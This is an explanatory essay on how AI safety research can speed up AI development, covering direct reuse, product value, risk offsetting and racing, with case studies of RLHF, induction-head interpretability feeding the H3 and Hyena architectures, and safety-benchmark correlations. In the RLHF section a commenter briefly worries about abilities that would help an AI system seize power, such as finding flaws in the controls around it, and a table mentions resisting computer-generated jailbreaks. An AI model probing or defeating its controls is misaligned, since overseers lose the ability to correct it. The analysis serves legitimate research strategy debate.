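# How AI safety research can speed up AI: direct reuse, product value, risk offsetting and racing

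## Four ways safety research can speed up AI

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems from doing harm through accident or misuse. It includes training methods that make a system behave more as its developer intends, tests for dangerous abilities, and tools for examining what happens inside a neural network. The companies that sell AI do much of this work themselves, and they read what universities and nonprofit groups publish. Some of this research helps them build stronger systems, or release existing ones sooner and to more people. That is awkward for researchers motivated by fear of a catastrophe, because faster progress leaves them less time to find and address the remaining dangers.

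Safety research can speed up AI through at least four processes, which people who discuss the problem tend to treat as one. These processes have different causes, so a remedy that stops one may not stop the others.

In direct reuse, a safety result itself makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. For example, research into how a language model keeps track of earlier text might lead to a design that handles longer texts. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) call this effect a capabilities externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*; it is also commonly called capabilities spillover. They distinguish between improving only a model's score on a safety measure and improving that score by making the model more capable in general. In the second case, the general improvement is the externality. They consider its effect on overall safety unclear, because a more intelligent system may avoid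 more mistakes but may also do more damage.

Safety work adds product value when it makes an AI product more useful or more trusted, and the revenue and investment that follow pay for faster development. For example, a chatbot that no longer invents court cases wins contracts with law firms, and the fees help pay for its successor's computing power. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes this effect for OpenAI's GPT-4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made GPT-4 more useful. Users might therefore be more willing to pay for it, which would give OpenAI more profit to spend on later training runs.

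In risk offsetting, a developer that believes its systems have become safer builds or releases more dangerous ones, or does so sooner, which cancels some or all of the safety gained. For example, a company might keep a model off the market for fear that it would help someone make a pathogen, then train a filter against such requests and release the model in March, rather than in June as it had expected. This is an instance of risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risk when an activity becomes safer, which economists have studied among drivers since the 1970s. Carlsmith (2022) argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that if a technology is hard to make safe, it doesn't follow that many people will use it unsafely, because they may adjust their use to how safe it is. By the same reasoning, they will use it more freely once it becomes safer.

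Race intensification requires at least two developers. Safety work changes how rivals respond to each other, so that all of them go faster. For example, a laboratory hears of a competitor's new safeguard, expects the competitor to release its next model early, and hurries to release its own first. Risk offsetting can also lead to an earlier release, but it doesn't require a rival. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces software for exploring trade-offs between safety and performance, worrying amounts of risk offsetting can occur without competition, although competition often makes it worse.

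Rivalry between laboratories can also do harm without speeding all of them up. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is forum shorthand for the probability of catastrophe) assumes that, without regulation, cautious laboratories will adopt more of the recommended safeguards than reckless ones will. It argues that the cautious laboratories then slow down, investors move to the reckless ones, and AI systems that help to build their own successors widen the gap. The post acknowledges that its weakest premise may be that higher safety standards slow a laboratory down. If that premise holds, safety research mainly changes which developers lead, by slowing some and sending some extra money to others. That could be worse for the world than a general speed-up.

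### Earlier accounts

Guest and colleagues come closest to a full list of the routes, though they sort them differently. Their "relative progress problem", in which capabilities advance faster than safeguards, covers direct reuse and product value, along with the worry that talk of dangerous AI makes people want to build it. They doubt that accidental insights matter much, because so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose. They also warn that researchers may win safety grants for what is really capabilities work. That falls outside the four routes, because no safety result speeds anything up. The case in which a well-behaved AI system serves a malicious owner also falls outside them.

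According to an informal argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, "capability" can mean either what a system is able to do or how well people can get what they want by using it. Safety research improves the second almost by definition, and it may improve the first if a system has to understand human psychology to learn human values. By the same argument, a developer might hold back a powerful system because disastrous failures would make it unprofitable and because its makers do not want to die. A safety result can weaken both reasons. This combines product value with risk offsetting, although a company could care a great deal about profit and very little about catastrophe.

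Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that RLHF, by making models more reliable, may have made some laboratories comfortable with releasing more capable models than they otherwise would. In a footnote, Trammell distinguishes this from the possibility that RLHF itself allowed more advanced capabilities. The first effect is risk offsetting, and the second is direct reuse. A single training method can produce both, which is one reason why people who argue about whether that method "accelerated AI" are often arguing about different effects.

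### What "speed" refers to

Speed can mean how quickly the capabilities of the best existing systems improve, when a given system is released to customers or the public, or how many people have access to a released system and for which tasks.

Direct reuse speeds up the growth of capabilities, while risk offsetting often speeds up release and use first. The pathogen filter doesn't make the model more capable, but it lets the company release the model to the public three months early, and the company may later offer it to customers it would once have refused. Trammell uses one variable for both how capable a system is and how widely its developer deploys it. This suits a question about total danger, but it can't show whether capabilities or deployment sped up.

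The three do affect one another. An earlier release brings in revenue earlier, and as Guest and colleagues note, heavier use produces more data on which a developer can train the next system. Releasing a system three months earlier may therefore lead to faster growth in capabilities a year later. Offsetting can also speed up that growth directly. Sufficiently capable systems may be dangerous even during training, so a developer with a new safeguard may begin a training run that it would otherwise have put off.

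*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that some safety problems are obvious to company leaders and policymakers, who are unlikely to allow deployment until those problems are solved. Other problems are obscure, and leaders may well deploy AI without solving them. Work on the obvious problems therefore brings forward the deployment of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, which leaves less time to solve the obscure ones. Wei Dai likens this to work on capabilities. Both can bring deployment forward, but solving an obvious safety problem need not make any system more capable.

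Commenters under the post raised two objections. One doubted that leaders would hold back even for problems they can see, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the developer xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot Grok. If leaders aren't holding back because of a problem, solving it can't make them move sooner. Another commenter distrusted any argument that a good thing is bad only because of how other people respond to it, and said that capabilities research is different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. Wei Dai replied that a more capable system also does its harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. That seems fair as a point about harm, but the two kinds of research still differ in their effect on speed. A published method for improving capabilities goes on helping every developer that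 adopts it, whereas a developer with a new safeguard could keep to its old release date.

### Fixed and chosen risk tolerance

Whether a developer keeps to its old date depends on its risk tolerance, the chance of catastrophe it will accept. A tolerance is fixed if it stays the same no matter how expensive safety is. Suppose a developer will accept a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, and its current model carries exactly that risk. A new safeguard halves the risk, which gives the developer room to build something more capable. If it uses all of that room, the risk returns to one in a thousand, and the safety work has increased capability without reducing risk. Some writers reserve the term "risk homeostasis" for this exact return to the starting level. But if the developer was already building the most capable system it could build or would want to release, it won't use the room, and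 the risk stays halved.

A developer's risk tolerance is chosen if the developer sets it by weighing gains against danger. When safety becomes easier to achieve, such a developer might take most of the benefit as lower risk. It might also end up running more risk than before, most obviously if it had refused to release a system and now decides the gains justify the danger.

Guest and colleagues describe that last case as a "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and a very safe system does little harm when released. At safety levels in between, release benefits the developer but is still a bad bet for society, which would bear much of the damage. A developer can release such a system even with an accurate view of the risk. A false sense of security is a separate problem, in which the people who decide on release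 think the system is safer than it is. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work would create such false confidence and lead to earlier deployment. They replied in 2022 that many companies lacked credible safety efforts at all, though they thought researchers should guard against the effect later. Outside audits can correct a mistaken belief, but they don't stop a developer that knows the risk and accepts it. For that case, Guest and colleagues propose licences, which would let a regulator block the release.

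### Four test questions

One safety result can speed up AI in several ways at once, so it is more useful to classify each effect than the result as a whole. Four questions are enough to classify most effects. Would the result help a developer that didn't care about risk? Would it help a developer with no customers? Would the effect disappear if the developer didn't believe the result made its systems safer? Would the effect disappear if there were only one developer?

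| Route | Helps a developer that cares nothing for risk? | Helps a developer with no customers? | Vanishes without the developer's belief? | Vanishes with only one developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Product value | Yes | No | No, if customers believe it | No |
| Risk offsetting | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Race intensification | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not if rivals believe it | Yes |

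A developer indifferent to catastrophe isn't holding back out of caution, so a safeguard wouldn't lead it to take more risks. It would still want a better architecture or a product that sells. The row for race intensification is less clear-cut because rivals speed up for different reasons. Some fear losing market share, and others think a more careless competitor will otherwise get there first. Only the last question clearly distinguishes this route from the others.

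Some effects are harder to classify. A model that makes fewer mistakes is worth more to customers, but the developer's own engineers can also use it to write the code for its successor. That second benefit counts as direct reuse because it doesn't depend on customers or on beliefs about catastrophe. Regulation complicates the question about belief. Guest and colleagues mention proposed rules that would require certain AI decisions to be explainable, and suggest that progress in understanding models' inner workings could help developers meet them. A developer might think the explanations worthless and still release its product if the regulator accepted them. The questions about belief and indifference to risk therefore apply to whoever controls the release, which is sometimes a government.

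### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A developer takes 15 months to produce each new generation of its model. Development takes 12 of them, and for the other 3 the finished model waits on a release condition, a safety requirement that it must meet before it goes out. Researchers outside the company then produce a new safety result, which saves time by all four routes:

| Route | Months saved | How |
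|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse | 0.3 | The technique makes development more efficient |
| Product value | 0.2 | Extra revenue buys computing power |
| Risk offsetting | 2.0 | The model meets the release condition sooner |
| Race intensification | 0.5 | Rivals speed up, and the developer hurries its own development to keep pace |

The savings total 3 months, which shortens the cycle from 15 months to 12. In five years, the developer releases five generations instead of four.

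Suppose the researchers had kept the technical content secret and given the developer only a finished safeguard to switch on. This would recover at most the 0.3 months lost to direct reuse, for a cycle of 12.3 months, and less if the developer's engineers worked out the technique from the tool. Customers would still trust the product more, the model would still meet its release condition early, and rivals would still expect the early release. Hiding the safeguard's existence would recover more, but Trammell points out that an insight no developer knows about makes no system safer. Guest and colleagues recommend restricted sharing for findings that help both safety and capabilities, but they acknowledge that it prevents other scientists from checking the work or building on it. In this example, restricted sharing would recover at most a tenth of the lost time. A rule that held the model for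 its original three months would recover 2 months, and pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability growth so that safety work and institutions can keep up, could in principle recover all 3.

Direct reuse's share of a tenth assumes a 15-month cycle, in which the developer starts work on the next generation only after releasing the last one. Many developers would start sooner. If this one starts its next model as soon as it finishes developing the current one, the wait before release doesn't affect the time between models, so a new model appears every 12 months before the safety result and every 11 months after it. The 2 months saved on the release condition then move the whole series of releases forward once, and the saving does not accumulate over generations. Direct reuse now accounts for 0.3 of the one month gained on each generation, nearly a third, which makes secrecy look like a more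 serious remedy.

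## Training from human feedback: a safety method reused to build products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research that sped up AI. Researchers who worried about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals did much of the work to develop it, and OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT. The forum post *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026) calls RLHF a standard example of "try to solve outer alignment and accidentally improve general capabilities", where outer alignment means giving a system an objective that matches what people want. How accurate that description is depends on what RLHF improved and how soon other people would have done the same thing.

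### How the method works

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a system according to a formula, such as the score in a game, but many tasks have no obvious formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a robot might satisfy a hand-written formula without doing what its owner wanted. They linked this difficulty to concerns that the objectives of AI systems may not match human values. They also wanted to solve it so that reinforcement learning could handle many more tasks.

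In the experiments, people watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, of an AI system controlling a simulated robot or playing an Atari game, and chose the better clip. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If one clip scores d points more than the other, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−d), so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means about 73%. Meanwhile, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the system to earn high scores from the reward model. Because the reward model provided most of the scores, people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

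Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings.
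3. Reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the version that had learned by imitation.

The team called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors compared their answers with GPT-3's on prompts from customers whose data the team had not used in training. They preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because many of the prompts came from people already using an early version of it and some of the contractors had helped to train it. However, the results were similar with contractors who had produced no training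 data, and with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

In 2025 and 2026, human ratings are only one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. Where no program can check it, another AI model often rates it. A commenter under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers AI ratings the weaker of these two methods, useful mainly in subjects such as philosophy where answers are hard to check. Training on AI ratings keeps the basic design of 2017 but replaces most of the human judges. RLHF therefore probably contributes less to models' strongest abilities than it did in 2022, although developers still use much of what its inventors built.

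### Capability, sales and release

RLHF may have made models more capable (direct reuse), made them easier to sell (product value), or made companies comfortable releasing them (risk offsetting). Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether RLHF made GPT-3 more capable by comparing the model with and without it on tests that don't depend on raters' preferences. The results were mixed. RLHF made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original kind of training into the last step, though the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests. But when the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text, InstructGPT, the model trained with RLHF, made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It also followed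 explicit constraints more reliably, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

These results suggest that RLHF mostly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use. That can still count as direct reuse, because RLHF substituted for a bigger model while using much less computing. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. OpenAI's raters preferred the resulting improvement to a hundredfold increase in model size. The team concluded that, at least for its customers' tasks, aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. A developer with no customers would benefit too, if its own engineers used the model for their work. But RLHF needs a pretrained model to start from, so it couldn't have replaced GPT-3.

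Testing the claim about sales would require figures on two products that differ only in whether they use RLHF, and the available comparisons are much rougher. The longest argument about them is in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), in which Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, defended the decision to work on the method. One commenter credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which by one bank's estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. Others pointed out that ChatGPT was also free, had a convenient chat window and ran on a better underlying model than the original GPT-3.

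Commenters under *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* then compared two similar models that OpenAI had sold: text-davinci-002, which learned by imitating highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested "real but modest" differences, although the models may also have had different training data. The commenter who credited RLHF responded by citing Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in 2023 and that soon became known for aggressive replies. He called it "economically unviable" and blamed the lack of RLHF, but he was relying on another person's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. According to a further comment, ordinary tests might miss such an effect because they measure average performance, whereas a large company also worries about what its chatbot will say to users who are trying to make it misbehave.

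In the InstructGPT experiment, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the version trained only on example answers about 73% of the time, so RLHF added something that customers were likely to notice. The preference rate doesn't measure how much more customers would have paid for it.

There is less evidence that RLHF made companies comfortable releasing their models, and Trammell's suggestion that it did is a conjecture. Evidence would have to show that RLHF affected a release decision, for example that a model met a release condition only after this training, or that a company held a model back until it had been trained with RLHF. InstructGPT would have been a poor reason for confidence. Its developers prioritized helpfulness during training, and the model usually followed instructions even when the result could be harmful. When asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3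 did.

A company might still have valued RLHF for preventing embarrassment. In the argument about ChatGPT, one side held that the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that they said controversial things. If fear of bad publicity had kept chatbots off the market, RLHF had product value because it removed that obstacle. But having the method doesn't force a company to release anything. According to Christiano, Anthropic had trained a very similar conversational model long before ChatGPT appeared and had used it only for research.

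### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano argued that RLHF hadn't mattered much to AI companies' revenue by early 2023, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it. He expected safety research in general to have little effect on the pace of AI progress, because safety researchers are few, aren't trying to speed anything up, and work in a field where each extra person adds less than the last. His wild guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

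He made a broader estimate in another forum discussion. If 10% more people worked directly on capabilities, he thought progress might speed up by about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters a lot. Safety researchers aren't trying to improve capabilities, so he thought they should speed up progress by less than 1% if they made up a tenth of the field and did nothing to limit spillover. Over five years, 1% comes to about 18 days.

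In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, the commenter who credited RLHF with ChatGPT's success estimated that the product had led to around $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. He replied that people had underestimated language models and would have noticed their mistake by the time GPT-4 came out, so it made more sense to ask how much investment had moved forward and by how long. But the commenter was counting total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, of which $10 billion was only 2% to 5%, and Christiano accepted that. He then estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) by one to four weeks. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money was aimed unusually directly at general AI. The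 commenter also attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies four to eight weeks or more for the method itself. Christiano's estimate for RLHF would be a small part of his one to four weeks, since he thought a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have had much the same effect.

These are guesses about one product. A more general calculation appears in a comment under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a forum post that criticises Christiano's argument. It multiplies three factors:

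- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the commenter puts at 1% to 10%.
- B is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
- C is how many months of safety progress it would take to make up for one month of faster capabilities. The guess is 10.

In one month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress and also bring capabilities forward by A × B months. Multiplying by C expresses that harm in months of safety progress. With A at 10%, the harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 10, or a tenth of the benefit. The result depends heavily on B, which the commenter believed many people in the safety community would put at 1, or even at 10 for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a percentage of the benefit, with C fixed at 10:

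| Safety researchers' share of the field (A) | B = 0.1 | B = 1 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |

The commenter settled on about 1%, reasoning that research accounts for less than a third of AI progress. Much of the rest comes from computing power, experience with products and the training of new people.

B is an average, however, so it can be low even when one project's B is very high. Suppose safety researchers work on a hundred projects of equal size, 99 of which do nothing for capabilities, and the last has a B of 10. The average is still 0.1. The commenter would then be right about safety research as a whole, and the critics could also be right about RLHF. Christiano allowed for this when he wrote that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

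A reply to his estimate of under 1% made a similar point about headcounts, arguing that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from safety researchers and that Christiano's early work on human feedback was a prime example. He answered that most such ideas don't affect progress and that RLHF was hardly a clever one. He thought people concerned about safety had accelerated AI mainly by training GPT-3, which they did on purpose.

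The 2017 paper supports Christiano on the origin of the idea. He and his colleagues listed ten papers from 2011 to 2016 on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and wrote that their method followed the same basic approach as two earlier ones. They added a way to make it work with large neural networks and difficult tasks. Later events give his argument less support. His critic observed that by the time ChatGPT appeared, more than two years after GPT-3, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff included many of the same people. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic objected that Schulman was motivated by safety too. Given this history, someone else would probably have used RLHF eventually, but a delay of a year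 or more seems plausible.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even a short delay matters. Few people work at the frontier of AI, so an idea that seems obvious to one of them may go unused for years. The post adds that small advances compound, and that the total would be large if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration in this way. This last point applies to researchers who count only their own contribution, but Christiano's estimate of under 1% already covers all safety researchers together.

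Several commenters noticed that the argument from compounding is weaker than it looks. Suppose that AI capabilities double every 12 months and a safety result raises them by 1% today. The absolute gap between the two paths keeps widening, but AI reaches every later milestone only about five days early. This lead stays the same length for any growth whose speed depends only on the level already reached. It would lengthen if the result also changed the growth itself, for example by attracting investors who would otherwise have stayed away, as ChatGPT may well have done. The lead may also shrink, because improving hardware and training people take time. One commenter thought that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring later milestones forward by only half a year.

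Whatever the right discount is, it applies to the benefits of RLHF as well. If others would have developed the method two years later, its inventors gave both safety researchers and product developers a two-year head start. One commenter concluded that work which would have happened anyway must be neutral. Christiano replied that the main effect of most science is to make things happen sooner. That is true, but it means that speeding up product development counts too. His critic also remembered defenders of RLHF arguing that the work might not happen without them. Anyone who makes that argument about the benefits has to accept it for the costs. Christiano conceded that much of the head start was wasted. Most of the follow-up research he had planned didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on other things until someone else developed RLHF.

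AI companies now spend far more on capabilities than they did in 2017, which strengthens the argument that they would develop general training techniques without help from safety researchers. A commenter under *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* expects companies to find any broadly useful technique on their own. The commenter worries more about abilities that no company is trying to build but that would help an AI system seize power, such as finding flaws in the controls around it. Safety researchers who create those abilities can't argue that someone else would soon have created them anyway.

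### Choosing projects and limiting publication

One way for safety researchers to avoid direct reuse would have been to leave RLHF to the product teams that needed it and study the failures it wouldn't fix. Christiano thought this would have been hard, because few people are interested in the flaws of a method that nobody has built, and because more ambitious safety proposals need the same components.

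Avoiding every topic with some spillover would do a lot of harm to safety research. The commenter who multiplied the three factors guessed that giving up 30% of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as shrinking the whole field by 30%. With spillover at 1% to 10% of the value of safety work, avoiding all these topics would do more harm than good. It makes more sense to avoid only the few projects with a very high B, if researchers can recognise them early enough. Christiano's critic says that for about two years before the 2023 argument, he had been warning that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. By then OpenAI had already applied it to language models.

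Researchers can also delay publication or share results with fewer people. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* recommends asking others to criticize a risky research plan before work begins, in public if the idea is safe to discuss, and committing in advance to rules for handling dangerous findings. Such rules would have done little to prevent the reuse of RLHF. The InstructGPT team worked at OpenAI, so the company could have built ChatGPT without publishing anything. Secrecy might have slowed its rivals, but it would also have kept the method from the outside researchers who have since documented its weaknesses.

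It is also hard to tell how much secrecy slows AI progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* cites chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step before answering. According to the post, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay drastically slowed progress. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it, so publishing it earlier would have made almost no difference.

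## Interpretability and safety benchmarks: how direct reuse is traced and measured

RLHF was a training method from the start, so product teams had an obvious use for it. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, is further from any product. Researchers in its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, try to reverse-engineer a trained model's computations, much as a programmer might work out what software does without its source code. They hope this will help people find dangerous behaviour before it does harm. But someone who understands how a model works may also see how to build a better one. In 2022, a finding from Anthropic's interpretability researchers helped inspire a new kind of language model.

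### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and use components called attention heads to pass information from one token to another. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies a circuit of two heads that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later reaches "Ada" again. One head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Lovelace" carries a record of "Ada". The other, called an induction head, finds that record and makes the model more likely to write "Lovelace" next. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence.

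The team suspected that induction heads produce most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict text better as it reads more of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and found that in-context learning improved sharply when induction heads formed. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of this ability. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a direct test on three models with up to 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

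Olsson and colleagues studied in-context learning for a safety reason, because it makes a model's behaviour after a long text harder to anticipate. In-context learning is also one of a language model's most useful abilities, so an explanation of it interests anyone who designs these models.

Among those designers were Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, who wanted a cheaper alternative to attention. A transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models (SSMs), which carry forward a running summary of the text, need much less computation for long texts but were worse at language. To find out why, the team used two small tests. In the induction head test, a model reads 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads a list of letters paired with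 numbers and must give the number that goes with one of the letters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two existing SSMs, the team's new design (H3) and ordinary attention:

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces (existing SSM) | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D (existing SSM) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
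| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that existing SSMs could neither remember a token that follows a particular event nor compare tokens across a text. They built H3 to do both. One SSM holds the most recent tokens, and a second can store a token for the rest of the text. The model compares tokens by multiplying the SSMs' outputs by other signals from the text.

The team then trained several models of about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens each. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The Gated State Spaces model scored 24.0, H3 scored 21.0 and a transformer scored 20.6. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 in the rest beat the transformer with a score of 19.6.

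These results also suggest that interpretability's contribution to H3 was limited. Replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 improved perplexity by 3.0 points, but adding two attention layers to Gated State Spaces improved it by 4.2 points, to 19.8. In the hybrid design, H3's advantage was only 0.2 points. H3 also drew on other work. Fu and colleagues trace associative recall to a 2016 paper on neural networks with short-term memory, and they took the multiplications from linear attention, an earlier way of reducing the computation attention requires. Much of the speed came from better use of graphics chips. Interpretability mainly gave the designers a reason to believe that success on two toy tests would carry over to real language.

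In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended the set of tests, which they described as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability", and generalised H3 into Hyena, a design that needed no attention layers. At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation. On texts of 64,000 tokens, it ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention.

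### Influence on leading models

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. A commenter replied that other researchers had also credited interpretability for advances in capabilities, but none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. The commenter attributed this to the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on hand-built structure.

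H3's later influence suggests that reply is overstated. In late 2023, Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead authors, designed the Mamba architecture with Albert Gu, simplifying the H3 layer. Companies including AI21 and NVIDIA have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Developers of the strongest closed models mostly keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar. Each new design also makes it harder to measure how much the research on induction heads contributed.

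A more recent example is attention sinks, tokens that attract a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the study of attention sinks and of unusually large values inside models with "numerous fundamental improvements". OpenAI used a related idea in gpt-oss, its 2025 models with downloadable weights. Each attention head has a learned setting that lets it attend to nothing, so it doesn't need a sink. This is a clearer case than H3 of a leading developer using knowledge of a model's internals, but a weaker case of safety research speeding up AI, because many of the people who studied sinks wanted to make models cheaper to run. The same essay acknowledges that such analyses can be informal and ad hoc, unlike most of what people call interpretability research.

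### Can researchers understand a model without helping to improve it?

H3 also helped prompt a wider discussion in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). According to this post, interpretability could improve capabilities by producing insights that developers apply directly, by inspiring new designs, or by giving developers tools to test changes faster. The post identified only two capabilities papers that drew substantially on interpretability, both of which cited induction heads. But it suggested that the field might have been too immature to help anyone, including safety researchers.

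One commenter expected the benefits of interpretability for safety and capabilities to grow together. The commenter thought that if researchers could understand a game-playing system like AlphaGo well enough to rewrite it by hand, they would also learn a lot about building stronger systems, but doubted that a lesser understanding would do much for safety. "I think it's all one tech tree", the commenter wrote, comparing AI to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors.

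Others disagreed about what follows from the small number of safety researchers. One argued that publishing interpretability research speeds up interpretability more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability. Another, commenting on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, expected most uses of a new insight to be in capabilities, because capabilities are easier to improve and more people are trying. Someone replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be worth a lot.

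H3 offers some support for that reply. Poli and colleagues cite at least seven earlier attempts to make attention more efficient, so architecture designers had plenty of other ideas. But the reply also depends on interpretability producing workable approaches to safety, and in 2023 even its defenders admitted that it had produced few.

### Correlating safety benchmarks with capability

Tracing one finding through a series of papers is slow, and it works only when designers name their influences. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more general way to look for what they call capabilities externalities. They asked researchers to report how much a new method improves both a safety measure and general ability, such as accuracy at recognising photographs. They expected large externalities from training models to satisfy users, because users prefer smarter models, and from work on truthfulness,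 because truthfulness includes accuracy.

Two years later, Hendrycks was part of a larger team that compared existing models instead of methods. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether models that do better on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
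2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and a model's value on it became its capability score. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and a small Qwen model scored −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

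A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6D/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If two lists rank four models in the same order except that the top two are swapped, D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. The team also estimated the computing power used to train 21 of the models and correlated that with the safety scores. The table gives some of their results:

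| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
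| GCG | Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
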